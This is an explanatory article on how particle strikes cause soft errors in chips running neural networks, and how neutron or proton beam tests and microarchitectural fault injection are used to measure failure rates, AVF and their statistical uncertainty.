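# Fault injection and radiation beam testing as ways to measure neural network reliability under soft errors

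## How can a particle strike change a neural network's output?

A soft error is a wrong value or signal in a computer chip, produced by a brief disturbance that leaves the hardware undamaged. Subatomic particles are the main cause. A particle that passes through a working chip can turn a stored 0 into a 1, or a 1 into a 0, and any program on that chip, including a neural network, may then compute with the wrong number. Many neural networks run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do thousands of small calculations in parallel, and some of those GPUs are used to steer cars or are installed in aircraft and satellites.

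Engineers have two main ways of measuring the risk from particle strikes, and each measures something different. In beam testing, they put a real chip in an intense stream of particles and count the errors. In fault injection, they deliberately corrupt a value in a simulated chip or in running software and record what happens to the output.

### Particles, charge and flipped bits

Particle strikes at ground level originate with cosmic rays, fast atomic nuclei from outside the solar system. When one hits the atmosphere, it sets off a cascade of millions or billions of secondary particles (Rauch, *Terrestrial Radiation Induced Soft Errors in Integrated Circuits*). Those that reach the ground and upset chips are mainly neutrons. *Soft Error Effects on Arm Microprocessors* (Bodmann, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) gives a ground-level flux of about 13 neutrons per square centimetre per hour.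 At an airliner's cruising altitude, the flux is roughly 300 times higher. In space, with no atmosphere in the way, protons and heavy ions strike the electronics directly.

Chips also contain their own source of radiation. In the late 1970s, an early Intel memory chip failed at random, and two Intel researchers, May and Woods, traced the failures to alpha particles from uranium and thorium in the ceramic lid. According to Rauch, the plant that made the ceramic had been using water polluted with uranium mine tailings. Cleaner materials have reduced this source but not removed it.

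A neutron carries no charge, so it cannot disturb a circuit until it hits an atomic nucleus. In one of Rauch's examples, a neutron hits a silicon nucleus and knocks out two protons and two neutrons. The unstable magnesium nucleus left behind then breaks up into a neutron, three helium nuclei and a carbon nucleus. Most of these fragments are charged, and they knock electrons loose as they pass through the silicon, freeing about 44 femtocoulombs of charge for every million electronvolts (MeV) of energy they lose. The electric field inside a nearby transistor collects part of that charge as a short pulse of current.

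The pulse changes the circuit's state only if it carries at least a minimum amount of charge, called the critical charge. *From MOSFETs to FinFETs* (Chatterjee, 2020) reports simulations of a flip-flop, a circuit that stores one bit, in which the critical charge is 1.8 femtocoulombs in a 28-nanometre manufacturing process and 0.9 in a 16-nanometre one. A fragment that loses 1 MeV nearby therefore frees almost fifty times the critical charge of the newer flip-flop, though the circuit collects only some of it. Smaller transistors have a lower critical charge, but they are also smaller targets and collect less charge, so the error rate per bit has fallen with each generation. The number of bits has grown over the same period, and Chatterjee finds that the error rate per chip has stayed roughly constant.

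If the charge from a particle strike lands in a storage cell, such as one bit of a register or a cache, the stored value changes and stays wrong until something overwrites it. Engineers call this a single-event upset (SEU). One particle can upset several neighbouring cells at once. If the charge lands in combinational logic, the gates that compute without storing anything, it produces a stray pulse that may last a fraction of a nanosecond. The pulse matters only if a storage element captures it as a wrong value.

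In either case the transistors still work normally afterwards, and the next write stores a correct value, so engineers call these errors soft. A particle can also cause a hard failure, for example by triggering latch-up, a short circuit that can burn out the device.

### From a flipped bit to a wrong prediction

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies an array of numbers, called a tensor, by stored weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple function. Most of this work is general matrix multiplication (GEMM). *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* (Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues, 2022) reports that GEMM made up 70% to 86% of the operations in the networks tested in neutron beams.

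If a neutron strikes a GPU running an object detector, a network that draws boxes around objects in an image and labels them, the resulting fault must pass through several levels before it can alter a box, and most of those levels can stop it.

At the circuit level, a stray pulse may fade before it reaches a storage element, or arrive when that element is not capturing a value. It may also reach a gate whose output does not depend on it. For example, an AND gate with a 0 on its other input outputs 0 with or without the pulse.

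The next level is the microarchitecture, which is how the processor's caches, registers, queues and pipeline are organised. A bit may flip in a part of the cache that the program never reads again, or in a register that the next instruction overwrites.

Even an instruction that reads the corrupted value can return the right answer. Multiplying a finite corrupted value by zero still gives zero, and if the error changes 3.1 to 3.2, a test for whether the value is positive gives the same result.

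After a particle strike puts a wrong number in a tensor, later operations may remove the error. Many networks use ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero, so an error disappears if the wrong and correct numbers are both negative. Other layers keep only the largest number in each small neighbourhood, so they can discard a wrong number too. The error can also spread, because each number feeds many sums in the next layer. In *Understanding error propagation in deep learning neural network (DNN) accelerators and applications*, Li, Hari and colleagues found that a network's resilience depends on its data types, the values themselves, how often the hardware reuses each value, and the types of layer.

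The last step is prediction, where the detector turns its final numbers into boxes and labels. A small change in a score usually changes neither.

A flipped bit in a memory address can make the program try to read a location it isn't allowed to read, and the system then stops the program. A fault in the part of a GPU that schedules work can corrupt all 32 threads in a group, so that one particle produces many wrong numbers.

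Researchers classify the results by their observable effect on the program. A masked fault has no effect on the program's output. A detected unrecoverable error (DUE) is a crash, a hang or a reported error that stops the program or the whole system. A silent data corruption (SDC) is worse in one respect, because the program finishes normally and nothing signals that the output is wrong.

For neural networks, Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues divide SDCs further into tolerable and critical ones. In a street scene with two pedestrians, a fault that lowers the detector's confidence in one of them from 0.93 to 0.92 changes the output but not the detection, so the SDC is tolerable. If one pedestrian's box disappears, or a box appears on an empty stretch of road, the SDC is critical. In the neutron tests on object detectors, between 5% and 61% of SDCs were critical, depending on the network and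 the GPU's settings, so a count of all SDCs can be a poor measure of danger.

DUEs outnumbered SDCs in every network configuration in the same tests. In *Experimental Findings on the Sources of Detected Unrecoverable Errors in GPUs*, Frost, Carro and Rech (2021) found that illegal memory accesses and interface errors were among the more likely sources of DUEs. A crash is visible and the computer can restart, but a car in traffic may not have time to wait for the restart.

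Tolerable errors are harder to distinguish from critical ones in a language model, where a soft error may make the text incoherent or shift its meaning, as *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (2026) describes. Most of the published evidence comes from vision networks. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) presents what it calls the first instruction-level injection study of language models.

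### Why it matters which bit flips

Many networks store their numbers in 32-bit floating point, a binary version of scientific notation. One bit holds the sign, eight bits hold an exponent *e*, and 23 bits hold a fraction. Outside a few special cases the value is

(−1)^sign × 2^(*e* − 127) × 1.fraction

where "1.fraction" is a binary number between 1 and 2. The number 0.5 is 2^−1 × 1.0, so its exponent field holds 126, or 01111110 in binary, and its fraction bits are all zero.

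If a particle strike flips the top exponent bit of 0.5 stored as a 32-bit float, the exponent field becomes 11111110, or 254, and the value becomes 2^127, about 1.7 × 10^38. Flipping the lowest fraction bit instead increases the value by 2^−1 × 2^−23, about 6 × 10^−8. The two events are physically the same. The table gives the result of a single flip at six of the 32 positions.

| Bit that flips in 0.5 | New value |
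|---|---|
| Sign | −0.5 |
| Top exponent bit | about 1.7 × 10^38 |
| Second exponent bit | about 2.7 × 10^−20 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1.0 |
| Top fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Lowest fraction bit | about 0.50000006 |

The effect of a bit flip depends on its direction as well as the bit's position. Flipping an exponent bit from 0 to 1 makes the number larger, sometimes enormously, while flipping one from 1 to 0 shrinks it towards zero. Ko, Yeon and colleagues (2026) point out in *RangeGuard* that shrinking a number can never produce an error bigger than its original value, and that a single flip in the fraction can change a number by at most half.

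Trained networks tend to have small weights, which a flip in the top exponent bit can make enormous. In *Balancing Robustness and Efficiency in Embedded DNNs Through Activation Function Selection*, Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe (2025) flipped bits in the parameters of networks that label every pixel of a driving scene. Over 99.9% of those parameters had magnitudes below 2, so their top exponent bit was 0 and could only flip from 0 to 1. Flips of that bit were the most destructive, while flips in the fraction caused a negligible number of errors. The final layer adds a fixed number, a bias, to the score of each of six classes. A top-exponent flip in a positive bias makes the network assign that class to every pixel, and the same flip in a negative bias stops it from ever assigning that class.

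The activation function between layers can limit the damage. ReLU passes a huge positive number through unchanged, whereas a sigmoid squeezes every input into the range from 0 to 1. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues measured a mean error rate of 4.21% with ReLU and 2.55% with the sigmoid in uncompressed networks, though the sigmoid reduced accuracy somewhat.

Language models may be more fragile than image classifiers. Ko and colleagues flipped random bits in ResNet-50, an image classifier, and in two Llama language models, all in a 16-bit format with the same exponent range as the 32-bit one. With one bit in a billion wrong, ResNet-50 kept its accuracy, but every run of Llama-3.1-8B did no better than guessing. They argue that a language model's layers can copy and amplify one bad number, while an image network's filters tend to dilute it. Size probably also explains part of the gap, because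 one wrong bit in a billion means more than a hundred flips in the weights of an eight-billion-parameter model and, on average, less than one in those of ResNet-50.

### What error-correcting code does

The standard defence for memory is error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits that let the hardware repair one flipped bit per word and usually detect two. A common arrangement adds eight check bits to every 64 bits of data. Each check bit records whether a particular subset of the data contains an odd or even number of ones. When the processor reads the word, a circuit recomputes the check bits and compares them with the stored ones. Each single flip produces a different pattern of mismatches, which identifies the bad bit so the circuit can flip it back. Two flips produce a pattern that matches no single bit, so the circuit can report the error but cannot repair it.

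That alarm normally stops the program, so ECC turns some errors that would have been silent into DUEs. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues found that turning on ECC raised the DUE rate of the networks they tested on an older GPU by up to 30%. Chip designers make double errors rarer by spacing out the bits of each word, so that one particle is unlikely to hit two of them.

ECC protects only data stored in the memories it covers. On the GPUs in those tests, it covered registers, shared memory and caches, but not the arithmetic units or the schedulers. If a particle corrupts a multiplication, the hardware computes check bits for the wrong product and stores them with it, so every later check passes.

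### How often faults occur, and how often they matter

Engineers state failure rates in FIT (failures in time), the expected number of failures per billion hours of operation. According to *Demystifying GPU Reliability* (Fernandes dos Santos, Hari and colleagues, 2021), neutrons at ground level upset one bit of 28-nanometre cache memory about 10^−16 to 10^−15 times an hour. At the upper rate, a GPU with a billion such bits would have one upset per million hours, or 1,000 FIT. That is over a century between upsets for a single GPU, but a data centre with 100,000 of them could expect one every ten hours.

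Those are upsets, however, and many of them end up masked. To get from upsets to failures one needs a second number, the probability that a fault, once it has occurred, changes the output or stops the program. For a given hardware structure this probability is called the architectural vulnerability factor (AVF). Natural strikes are so rare that two will almost never affect the same run of a program, so the contributions of the different parts of the chip simply add up:

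failure rate of a program = sum over all structures of (rate of faults in the structure × probability that a fault there causes a visible error)

A beam test measures the total failure rate. Particles cause faults, the chip and the program mask some of them, and the experimenter counts the remaining errors and converts the count into FIT. The count alone cannot separate how often faults occur from how likely they are to cause an error, or show which structure the errors came from. In fault injection, the engineer introduces the faults deliberately and measures how many cause errors. If 50 of 1,000 faults injected into a register file produce wrong outputs, then 5% of such faults matter, but the test does not measure how often they occur. To turn that 5% into a failure rate, the engineer needs a fault rate from another source, often a beam test.

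Suppose one chip suffers faults at 1,000 FIT, 5% of which cause failures, and another suffers faults at 100 FIT, 50% of which cause failures. A beam test would measure a failure rate of 50 FIT for both. Fault injection would give 5% for the first and 50% for the second, and anyone who mistook those percentages for failure rates would conclude that the first chip was ten times safer.

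## How does a beam test measure an error rate?

A chip with a failure rate of 50 FIT fails about once in 2,300 years. A thousand such chips under natural radiation would together fail less than once every two years, which is too slow for an engineer who wants to count a hundred failures. A beam sends hundreds of millions of times as many neutrons through the chip each second, so a single chip can produce a hundred failures in hours or days.

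### Making the neutrons

Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues tested their GPUs at two facilities, ChipIR at the Rutherford Appleton Laboratory in England and LANSCE at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. At ChipIR, an accelerator fires 800 MeV protons at a tungsten target, and the beamline extracts the resulting fast neutrons (*Evaluation of spectrum and fluxes of the ChipIr facility*, 2025).

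Both facilities shape the beam so that its mix of neutron energies resembles the atmosphere's, because a neutron's chance of upsetting a circuit depends on its energy. Cazzaniga (2019), in *System level testing in ChipIr*, explains the usual convention from JEDEC, the semiconductor industry's standards body. Engineers count only neutrons above 10 MeV, both in the beam and in nature, and scale the error rate by the ratio of the two. Very slow neutrons can also upset chips, and ChipIR has cadmium filters to remove them.

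### Aiming at the chip

The experimenters mount the circuit board on a frame or movable table and line up the chip with the beam. A collimator, a thick block with an opening in it, sets the size of the beam spot. *ChipIr*, a technical description by the facility's operator, ISIS, lists openings from 3 to 40 centimetres square, and LANL offers round spots from 1 to 4.5 inches across.

The right beam width depends on what the experimenters want to measure. A GPU board usually carries its main memory in separate chips beside the processor, and if the beam covers both, a wrong output could come from either. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues used a beam 2 centimetres wide on the older of their two GPUs, a Tesla K40, to avoid hitting the memory when they switched off ECC protection. On the newer Tesla V100, the memory is too close to the processor for that, so they tested it only with ECC on.

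In *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (2025), Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues at Google put a Trillium TPU, one of the company's machine learning chips, in a proton beam. The beam was 8 centimetres wide so that it would cover the memory stacks as well as the processor.

Sometimes experimenters cannot be sure which components the beam hit. In *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator* (2026), the operator noted a field of about 20 millimetres, but the facility recorded a 25-millimetre collimator. The accelerator chip's package is 19 millimetres wide, so the beam may also have hit the edge of the memory chip next to it.

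### Running the workload

Before turning on the beam, the experimenters run the program and save its correct output, often called the golden output. They then run the program repeatedly on the same input with the beam on. After each run, software compares the output with the golden one and logs any mismatch as an SDC. For a neural network, the experimenters also check whether the boxes or labels changed, which separates critical SDCs from tolerable ones.

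Crashes need a different set-up because nobody can enter the beam room to restart the computer. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues used two watchdogs. The software watchdog kills and restarts the program if it stops responding for too long. If the operating system freezes, the host computer stops answering network messages, and the hardware watchdog, a power switch controlled over the network, turns the computer off and on again. The experimenters log both kinds of event as DUEs.

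The beam keeps running while a computer reboots, loads a network or checks a result, and the neutrons that arrive during that time produce no data. *Radiation Experiments on AI accelerators* (Rech, 2024) proposes that at least 90% of beam time should yield data. Booting a GPU can take minutes, and because DUEs are the most common failure, slow restarts waste a lot of beam time. Very short tests also waste it. Checking the result of a single addition takes about as long as the addition, so half the neutrons may be lost.

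The experimenters must also leave this dead time out of the fluence, the number of neutrons per square centimetre by which they later divide the error count. Otherwise they would include neutrons that could not have caused a recorded error, and the error rate would be too low. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues exposed each network to the beam for at least 24 hours, excluding set-up, checking and recovery.

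The host computer also needs protection because scattered neutrons can reach it in the same room. Rech's team shields the motherboard, disk and power supply with boron, which absorbs slow neutrons, but still has two or three failures per run.

### From a count to a failure rate

At the end of the test the experimenters have a number of errors and a fluence. Two formulas turn these into a failure rate:

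cross section = errors / fluence

FIT = cross section × natural flux × 10^9

The cross section is in square centimetres. It is like the area of a small target on the chip, where every neutron that hits the target causes an error. The natural flux is 13 neutrons per square centimetre per hour at sea level, and 10^9 is the number of hours in the definition of FIT.

If a GPU produced 100 errors at a fluence of 10^11 neutrons per square centimetre, its cross section would be 10^−9 square centimetres. Multiplying that by the sea-level flux of about 13 neutrons per square centimetre per hour, and by 10^9 hours, gives 13 FIT, or one error in about 8,800 years.

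Neither formula includes the program's running time. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues point out in *Demystifying GPU Reliability* that a run that takes twice as long on the same hardware has twice the errors but also receives twice the neutrons, so the ratio of errors to neutrons stays the same.

The formulas work for any event the experimenters can count, including upsets that never reach the output. In *Shooting Neutrons at Neurons*, Nijsink, Endres Forlin and colleagues (2026) tested a spiking neural network, whose artificial neurons communicate in brief pulses. They ran it on a reprogrammable chip at ChipIR, making a 20-minute pass over 6,000 images of handwritten digits 21 times. Comparing the stored weights before and after, they found 492 flipped bits at a fluence of 1.18 × 10^11, which gives a cross section of 4.17 × 10^−9 square centimetres, or 54 FIT at sea level. This is the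 upset rate of the weight memory, not the failure rate of the network. The network used only about 4% of those bits, and its accuracy held steady at around 82% during these runs.

### How many errors are enough?

Errors in a beam arrive at random, so repeating the same test would give a different count. The counts follow a Poisson distribution, in which the standard deviation is the square root of the expected count. For 100 errors, the standard deviation is about 10, and the 95% interval extends about two standard deviations, or 20 errors, each way. The hypothetical GPU's 13 FIT is therefore uncertain by about 20% in either direction. Halving that uncertainty requires four times as many errors, which takes four times the beam exposure.

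The table shows the rates and exact 95% intervals for different counts at the same fluence.

| Errors at 10^11 neutrons/cm² | FIT | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 to 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.003 to 0.7 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 0.6 to 2.4 |
| 100 | 13 | 10.6 to 15.8 |
| 400 | 52 | 47 to 57 |

Agiakatsikas, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Voltage Scaling on Soft Errors Susceptibility of Multicore Server CPUs*, give a rule of thumb that a beam test can stop at 100 events or at a fluence of 10^11. They tested an Arm server processor running scientific benchmark programs, not neural networks, at the Canadian laboratory TRIUMF. Their beam time ran out 165 minutes into the last session, after a total of 13 SDCs and crashes. With so few events, the true rate could be anywhere from about half to 1.7 times the measured rate.

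The two halves of the rule are not equivalent. A chip with a small cross section may produce only a handful of errors at 10^11 neutrons, which leaves the confidence interval wide despite the high fluence. The problem is worse for neural networks, because the errors of most interest are only a fraction of the total. In Rech's tests of an object detector, critical SDCs were about a tenth as common as SDCs overall. A campaign that collects 100 SDCs may contain only about ten critical ones.

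When a beam test produces almost no failures, the experimenter can give only an upper limit on the error rate. *Trikarenos* (2024) exposed a fault-tolerant processor to 2.91 × 10^12 protons per square centimetre and counted one system crash, based on the assumption that the chip would have failed just after the test. The 95% upper limit for the crash cross section was 1.91 × 10^−12 square centimetres, more than five times the value obtained by dividing one crash by the fluence.

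A longer test does not remove errors in measuring the beam. At TRIUMF, the absolute neutron flux is uncertain by about 20%. An error in the flux shifts every result from the beam in the same direction, so a comparison between two programs in the same beam is more reliable than either program's FIT rate.

### Keeping to one fault at a time

In a beam, unlike in nature, two particles can easily affect the same run of a program, and together they may cause an error that neither would cause alone. For example, ECC hardware repairs a single flipped bit in a word, but two flips in the same word stop the program. Scaling the measured error rate down to the natural flux doesn't correct for this. The rate of errors that need one particle is proportional to the flux, but the rate of errors that need two is proportional to its square, so the scaled rate greatly overstates errors that need two particles.

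For this reason, Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues and Bodmann and colleagues kept the observed rate below one error per 1,000 runs. At that rate, if errors strike independently, only about one faulty output in 2,000 involves a second error. A second fault is more common than a second error, since many faults are masked. If only 5% of faults cause errors, one error per 1,000 runs means one fault per 50 runs, and about 2% of faulty outputs come from runs with another fault. That is still small compared with the 20% counting uncertainty.

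The limit also restricts the length of a run. At 3.5 million neutrons per square centimetre per second, the flux that both teams quote, the hypothetical GPU receives 10^11 neutrons per square centimetre in about eight hours and makes an error every 286 seconds on average. To stay below one error per 1,000 runs, each run must take less than 0.29 seconds, so a slower program needs a weaker beam.

Sometimes the beam is too strong for the test to run. On their first day at TRIUMF, Agiakatsikas and colleagues put the server in the centre of the beam, where it kept crashing before it finished booting. The tests worked after they raised the board by 5 to 10 centimetres into the beam's halo, where the flux was 60% of that at the centre. They had also chosen small inputs so that each benchmark finished in under 5 seconds, because they expected about one memory upset every 4.8 seconds. Allowing about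 one upset per run is a much looser standard than one error per 1,000 runs, but the processor's caches could correct most of the upsets.

If a fault leaves a wrong number in memory and a later run uses it as input, the later output will be wrong too. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues attribute this later error to the earlier run and do not count it again.

### Checking the "years of natural exposure"

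Researchers often restate a beam test as years of natural exposure. At 13 neutrons an hour, each square centimetre naturally receives about 114,000 neutrons a year, so they divide the test's fluence (neutrons per square centimetre) by 114,000. The longest session run by Agiakatsikas and colleagues reached 1.49 × 10^11 neutrons per square centimetre, which they correctly give as 1.3 million years.

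Dividing the beam's flux by the natural flux gives the acceleration factor, the number of hours of natural exposure in one hour of beam.

| Beam | Neutrons above 10 MeV per cm² per second | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|---|
| ChipIR, operator's figure | 5.8 million | 1.6 × 10^9 |
| ChipIR, as the GPU and Arm teams quote it | 3.5 million | 9.7 × 10^8 |
| LANSCE, stronger beam | 2.2 million | 6.1 × 10^8 |
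| TRIUMF, halo | 1.5 million | 4.2 × 10^8 |
| LANSCE, weaker beam | 1.2 million | 3.3 × 10^8 |

The GPU and Arm teams describe their 3.5 million neutrons per second as about eight orders of magnitude above the natural flux, but the difference is almost exactly nine. Their conversions from beam time to years of natural exposure contain the same error. In *Demystifying GPU Reliability*, Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues convert 1,224 beam hours into more than 13 million years, but the quoted flux gives about 135 million. Bodmann and colleagues convert 1,600 hours into more than 18 million years, but the total should be about 177 million. Both published totals fit a factor of 10^8. The weaker beams at LANSCE cannot explain the gap, since 1,224 hours in even the weakest would equal 46 million years, and Bodmann and colleagues used only ChipIR.

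The neutron study of neural networks has a larger discrepancy. It reports a total equivalent to more than 380,000 years of natural exposure, but it tested each network for at least 24 hours, which at the quoted flux equals 2.7 million years.

The years are only an illustration and do not enter the FIT formula, so the teams' failure rates are unaffected if they divided their errors by the right fluence. This is hard to confirm from outside because published rates for memory made in 28-nanometre processes vary by more than a factor of ten. Agiakatsikas and colleagues measured about 2 FIT per megabit and cite an earlier test that found about 13. Bodmann and colleagues' figure works out at 26. Part of the spread arises because a memory test reads every cell, while a normal program leaves many upsets undiscovered.

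### Protons and heavy ions

Neutron beams represent conditions on the ground or in an aircraft. For satellites, engineers use protons and heavy ions. A heavy ion frees charge along its path and upsets a cell directly if it deposits enough energy per unit of length, as *Development of wide-field low-energy X-ray imaging detectors for HiZ-GUNDAM* (2016) explains. Most protons pass through with little effect, but a few hit a silicon nucleus, and the fragments upset the circuit much as they do after a neutron strike.

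To estimate an error rate from heavy-ion tests, engineers measure the cross section at several levels of energy deposition and combine those measurements with the mix of ions expected in a particular orbit. Multiplying a heavy-ion result by 13 does not give a FIT rate.

The particles also differ in how far they travel through matter. Neutrons pass easily through packaging and heat sinks. Heavy ions stop so quickly that Rech's team had to thin the chip first. Protons lie in between. The 67 MeV protons in Google's test travel about 18 millimetres in aluminium but only 6.5 in copper, so Agüera y Arcas and colleagues irradiated the TPU from below to avoid its main heat sink. The protons still lost energy on the way and reached the chip with a range of energies below 67 MeV.

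In Rech's comparison, the heavy-ion beam had practical advantages over the neutron beam. During the neutron tests at ChipIR, his team had three permanent failures in the host's memory, and disks and small control computers also failed. In the heavy-ion test, one TPU got stuck, and a reboot fixed it. The team could also adjust the error rate in the heavy-ion beam.

### Single events and accumulated dose

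Besides causing soft errors, charged particles gradually degrade a chip's transistors by building up charge in its insulating layers. Engineers measure the total ionising dose in rads, where one rad is a hundredth of a joule absorbed per kilogram. A FIT rate can describe soft errors but not dose effects, because dose effects depend on how much radiation the chip has already received.

A proton beam causes both cumulative dose damage and single-event errors, so experimenters have to separate them. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues recorded the dose at which each part of the TPU began to misbehave. The memory did so first, at 2,000 rad, compared with about 750 rad expected over a five-year mission. They calculated the cross sections for single events separately. One rad corresponded to about 7.9 million protons per square centimetre, so one uncorrectable memory error every 44 rad gives a cross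 section of about 3 × 10^−9 square centimetres. The HiZ-GUNDAM team, who were testing chips for a space telescope, measured the upset rate and also watched for a rise in the chip's current.

Neutron tests largely avoid this complication. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues treat neutron faults as independent, so that earlier faults do not change a chip's sensitivity to later ones.

### What the count leaves out

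Because a beam test records only outcomes, an unexpected result can be hard to explain. In their longer tests, Nijsink and colleagues saw the network's accuracy collapse suddenly in two of six four-hour runs, although flipped weights should have reduced it gradually. They suspect faults outside the weight memory, but the beam test could not show where.

Some recorded failures may start outside the chip. Bodmann and colleagues note that the beam can also hit interfaces on the test board, which may freeze the system and make the processor seem less reliable than it is. This mostly affects the DUE rate, because a frozen interface is more likely to stop a program than to change its output without being noticed.

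A result also applies only to the set-up tested. Rech points out that his team tests one model, trained in one way on one data set, with a few images, and that they have to repeat the test if any of these changes.

Many published rates have no units. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues divided their neural network results by a baseline to avoid revealing commercially sensitive information, and used a different baseline for each GPU. The results show that two of the networks crashed up to five times as often as YOLO, the simplest object detector on the older GPU, but not how many crashes per year to expect from any of them.

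## How does microarchitectural fault injection work?

A beam test shows how often a chip fails but not where in the chip each failure started. In a simulated chip, engineers choose which bit flips and when, so they know where the fault began. They can also run the simulation before the chip is made, while adding protection is still cheap.

Microarchitectural fault injection uses a simulator that chip designers use mainly to predict how fast a planned chip will run programs. The simulator reproduces a processor's caches, registers, queues and pipeline one clock cycle at a time. It represents most of the chip's storage, but not the individual logic gates.

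Kaliorakis, Tselonis and colleagues (2015), in *Differential Fault Injection on Microarchitectural Simulators*, presented GeFIN, which injects faults into gem5, a simulator of ordinary processors. Sartzetakis, Papadimitriou and Gizopoulos (2022), in *gpuFI-4*, injected faults into Nvidia GPUs modeled in the GPGPU-Sim simulator.

### One injection, step by step

Suppose an engineer wants to know how sensitive a program is to upsets in a 32 KB data cache. The engineer first runs the program on the simulator without faults and saves the output and the number of cycles it took. The injector then randomly picks one of the cache's 262,144 bits and one cycle of the run. It runs the program again, flips that bit at that cycle, and lets the simulation continue to the end. It compares the output with the saved one, records the result, and starts over with a new bit and cycle.

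Bodmann and colleagues used GeFIN in this way on models of two Arm processors, the Cortex-A5 and the Cortex-A9. They injected 176,000 faults in total, with at least 1,000 in each structure they studied. The test programs were a checksum, a Fourier transform, a sort and a matrix multiplication, and did not include a neural network.

Many runs can stop early. *gem5-MARVEL* (Chatzopoulos, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2024) describes a newer injector for gem5 that ends a run if the flipped bit is in an unused entry, or if the program overwrites the bit before reading it. The fault can then no longer affect anything, so the injector records it as masked.

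The remaining runs end in a masked fault, an SDC or a DUE. gpuFI-4 divides DUEs into crashes and timeouts, and counts a run as a timeout if it takes more than twice as long as the fault-free run. It also separately counts faults that leave the output correct but change the number of cycles. On a simulated RTX 2060, these made up nearly 4% of masked faults on average.

Both tools normally flip a single bit. In Bodmann and colleagues' beam tests of the real processors, more than 95% of observed cache errors were single-bit flips. When Sartzetakis and colleagues flipped three bits at once, the probability of a visible error roughly doubled for most programs.

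An injector is software and can have bugs. To check theirs, Chatzopoulos and colleagues wrote a program that fills the data cache with zeros, waits while the injector flips a bit, and adds up everything in the cache. Any flip should make the sum nonzero, and all 10,000 injections did so.

Cache injection is harder in the GPU simulator because its caches record which memory addresses they hold but not the data. gpuFI-4 therefore marks the target cache line instead of flipping a bit immediately. If the program next reads that line, gpuFI-4 flips the bit in the value the program receives. If the program writes to the line first, or the cache replaces it, gpuFI-4 removes the mark and the fault has no effect.

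### What the AVF measures

For each structure, the engineer divides the number of harmful faults by the number injected:

AVF = (SDCs + DUEs) / faults injected

The injector picks from all the bits in the hardware structure, including those that hold no useful data at that moment, because a particle can hit any of them. A software injector corrupts only values the program has just computed, so the percentage of its faults that cause errors is usually much higher.

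A corrupted bit may not affect the program even if it is in use. Papadimitriou and Gizopoulos, in *Demystifying the System Vulnerability Stack*, give the example of a processor that guesses which way the program will branch and executes instructions ahead of time. If one of those instructions reads a corrupted register but the guess is wrong, the processor discards the result.

The AVF depends on the program as well as the chip. Chatzopoulos and colleagues ran 15 ordinary programs on a simulated Arm processor, and the AVF of its data cache ranged from 4.3% to 44.9%. An AVF measured with a sorting program therefore can't be used for a neural network on the same chip. In the RISC-V version of the processor, giving the register file fewer registers raised its AVF, because the program then used each one more heavily.

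Designers can also estimate AVF without injecting faults, by tracking how long each piece of useful data stays in a structure. This method, called ACE (architecturally correct execution) analysis, is much faster than fault injection. However, Chatzopoulos and colleagues report that it can overestimate AVF by up to three times, and it does not separate SDCs from crashes.

### How many injections are enough?

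If the program in the earlier example runs for 100 million cycles, there are about 2.6 × 10^13 combinations of bit and cycle. Nobody can simulate them all, so engineers take a random sample, as pollsters do. The margin of error depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the number of possible faults:

margin = z × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here *n* is the number of injections, *p* is the AVF as a fraction, and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence or 2.58 for 99%. Since engineers don't know the AVF in advance, they usually set *p* to 0.5, which gives the widest margin of error.

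| Injections | Confidence | Margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95% | 3.1 |
| 1,000 | 99% | 4.1 |
| 3,000 | 99% | 2.35 |
| 10,000 | 95% | 1.0 |

Bodmann and colleagues made 1,000 injections per structure and report a margin of error of 4 percentage points at 99% confidence. Yang, Papadimitriou and colleagues made 3,000 injections with gpuFI-4 in *GPU Reliability Assessment* and report a margin of 2.35 points. Sartzetakis and colleagues also made 3,000 injections but report a margin below 2 points at 99% confidence. The formula gives a margin that small only if less than about 24% or more than about 76% of the faults cause failures.

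A margin of error of a few percentage points or less can be large relative to a small AVF. On the Cortex-A9, fewer than 3% of faults in the register file caused SDCs. If the rate were exactly 3%, a campaign of 1,000 injections would produce about 30 SDCs, and the margin of error at 99% confidence would be 1.4 percentage points, almost half the estimate. If one in ten of those SDCs were critical, as Rech found for an object detector, there would be only about three critical SDCs, too few to compare two networks.

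### Correcting for registers that the simulator does not create

Each of the RTX 2060's 30 streaming multiprocessors (Nvidia's name for its processing blocks) has 65,536 registers. A program rarely uses all of them, and a particle that hits an idle register in a real GPU does no harm.

GPGPU-Sim has no fixed register file. As Yang and colleagues explain, it creates registers for each thread when the thread starts and deletes them when the thread ends. gpuFI-4 picks a random running thread and then one of that thread's registers, so it can only hit registers in use. The raw percentage of failures is too high as a result, and the engineer has to multiply it by the fraction of the register file that the program occupies:

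fraction in use = registers per thread × mean number of running threads / registers in the multiprocessor

If a program uses 32 registers per thread and a multiprocessor runs 512 threads on average, the program occupies 16,384 of the multiprocessor's 65,536 registers, or 25%. If 40% of the faults injected into those occupied registers cause failures, the AVF of the register file is 40% × 25%, or 10%.

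Without the correction, a program that uses only a few registers could look far more vulnerable than it is. Shared memory, which the simulator creates separately for each block of threads, needs a similar correction. The caches don't, because the injector can choose any line, including an empty one. The correction is approximate because it uses the mean number of running threads, and the actual number changes during a run.

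After this correction, the register file's AVF in Sartzetakis and colleagues' tests of twelve general GPU benchmarks ranged from about 0.5% to 29%, depending on the program and the GPU. The benchmark closest to a neural network was backpropagation, the algorithm used to train neural networks, and it had the lowest AVF.

### From AVF to a failure rate

A structure's fault rate is its number of bits times the rate at which each bit flips, so the program's failure rate is:

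FIT = sum over structures of (AVF × size in bits × raw fault rate per bit)

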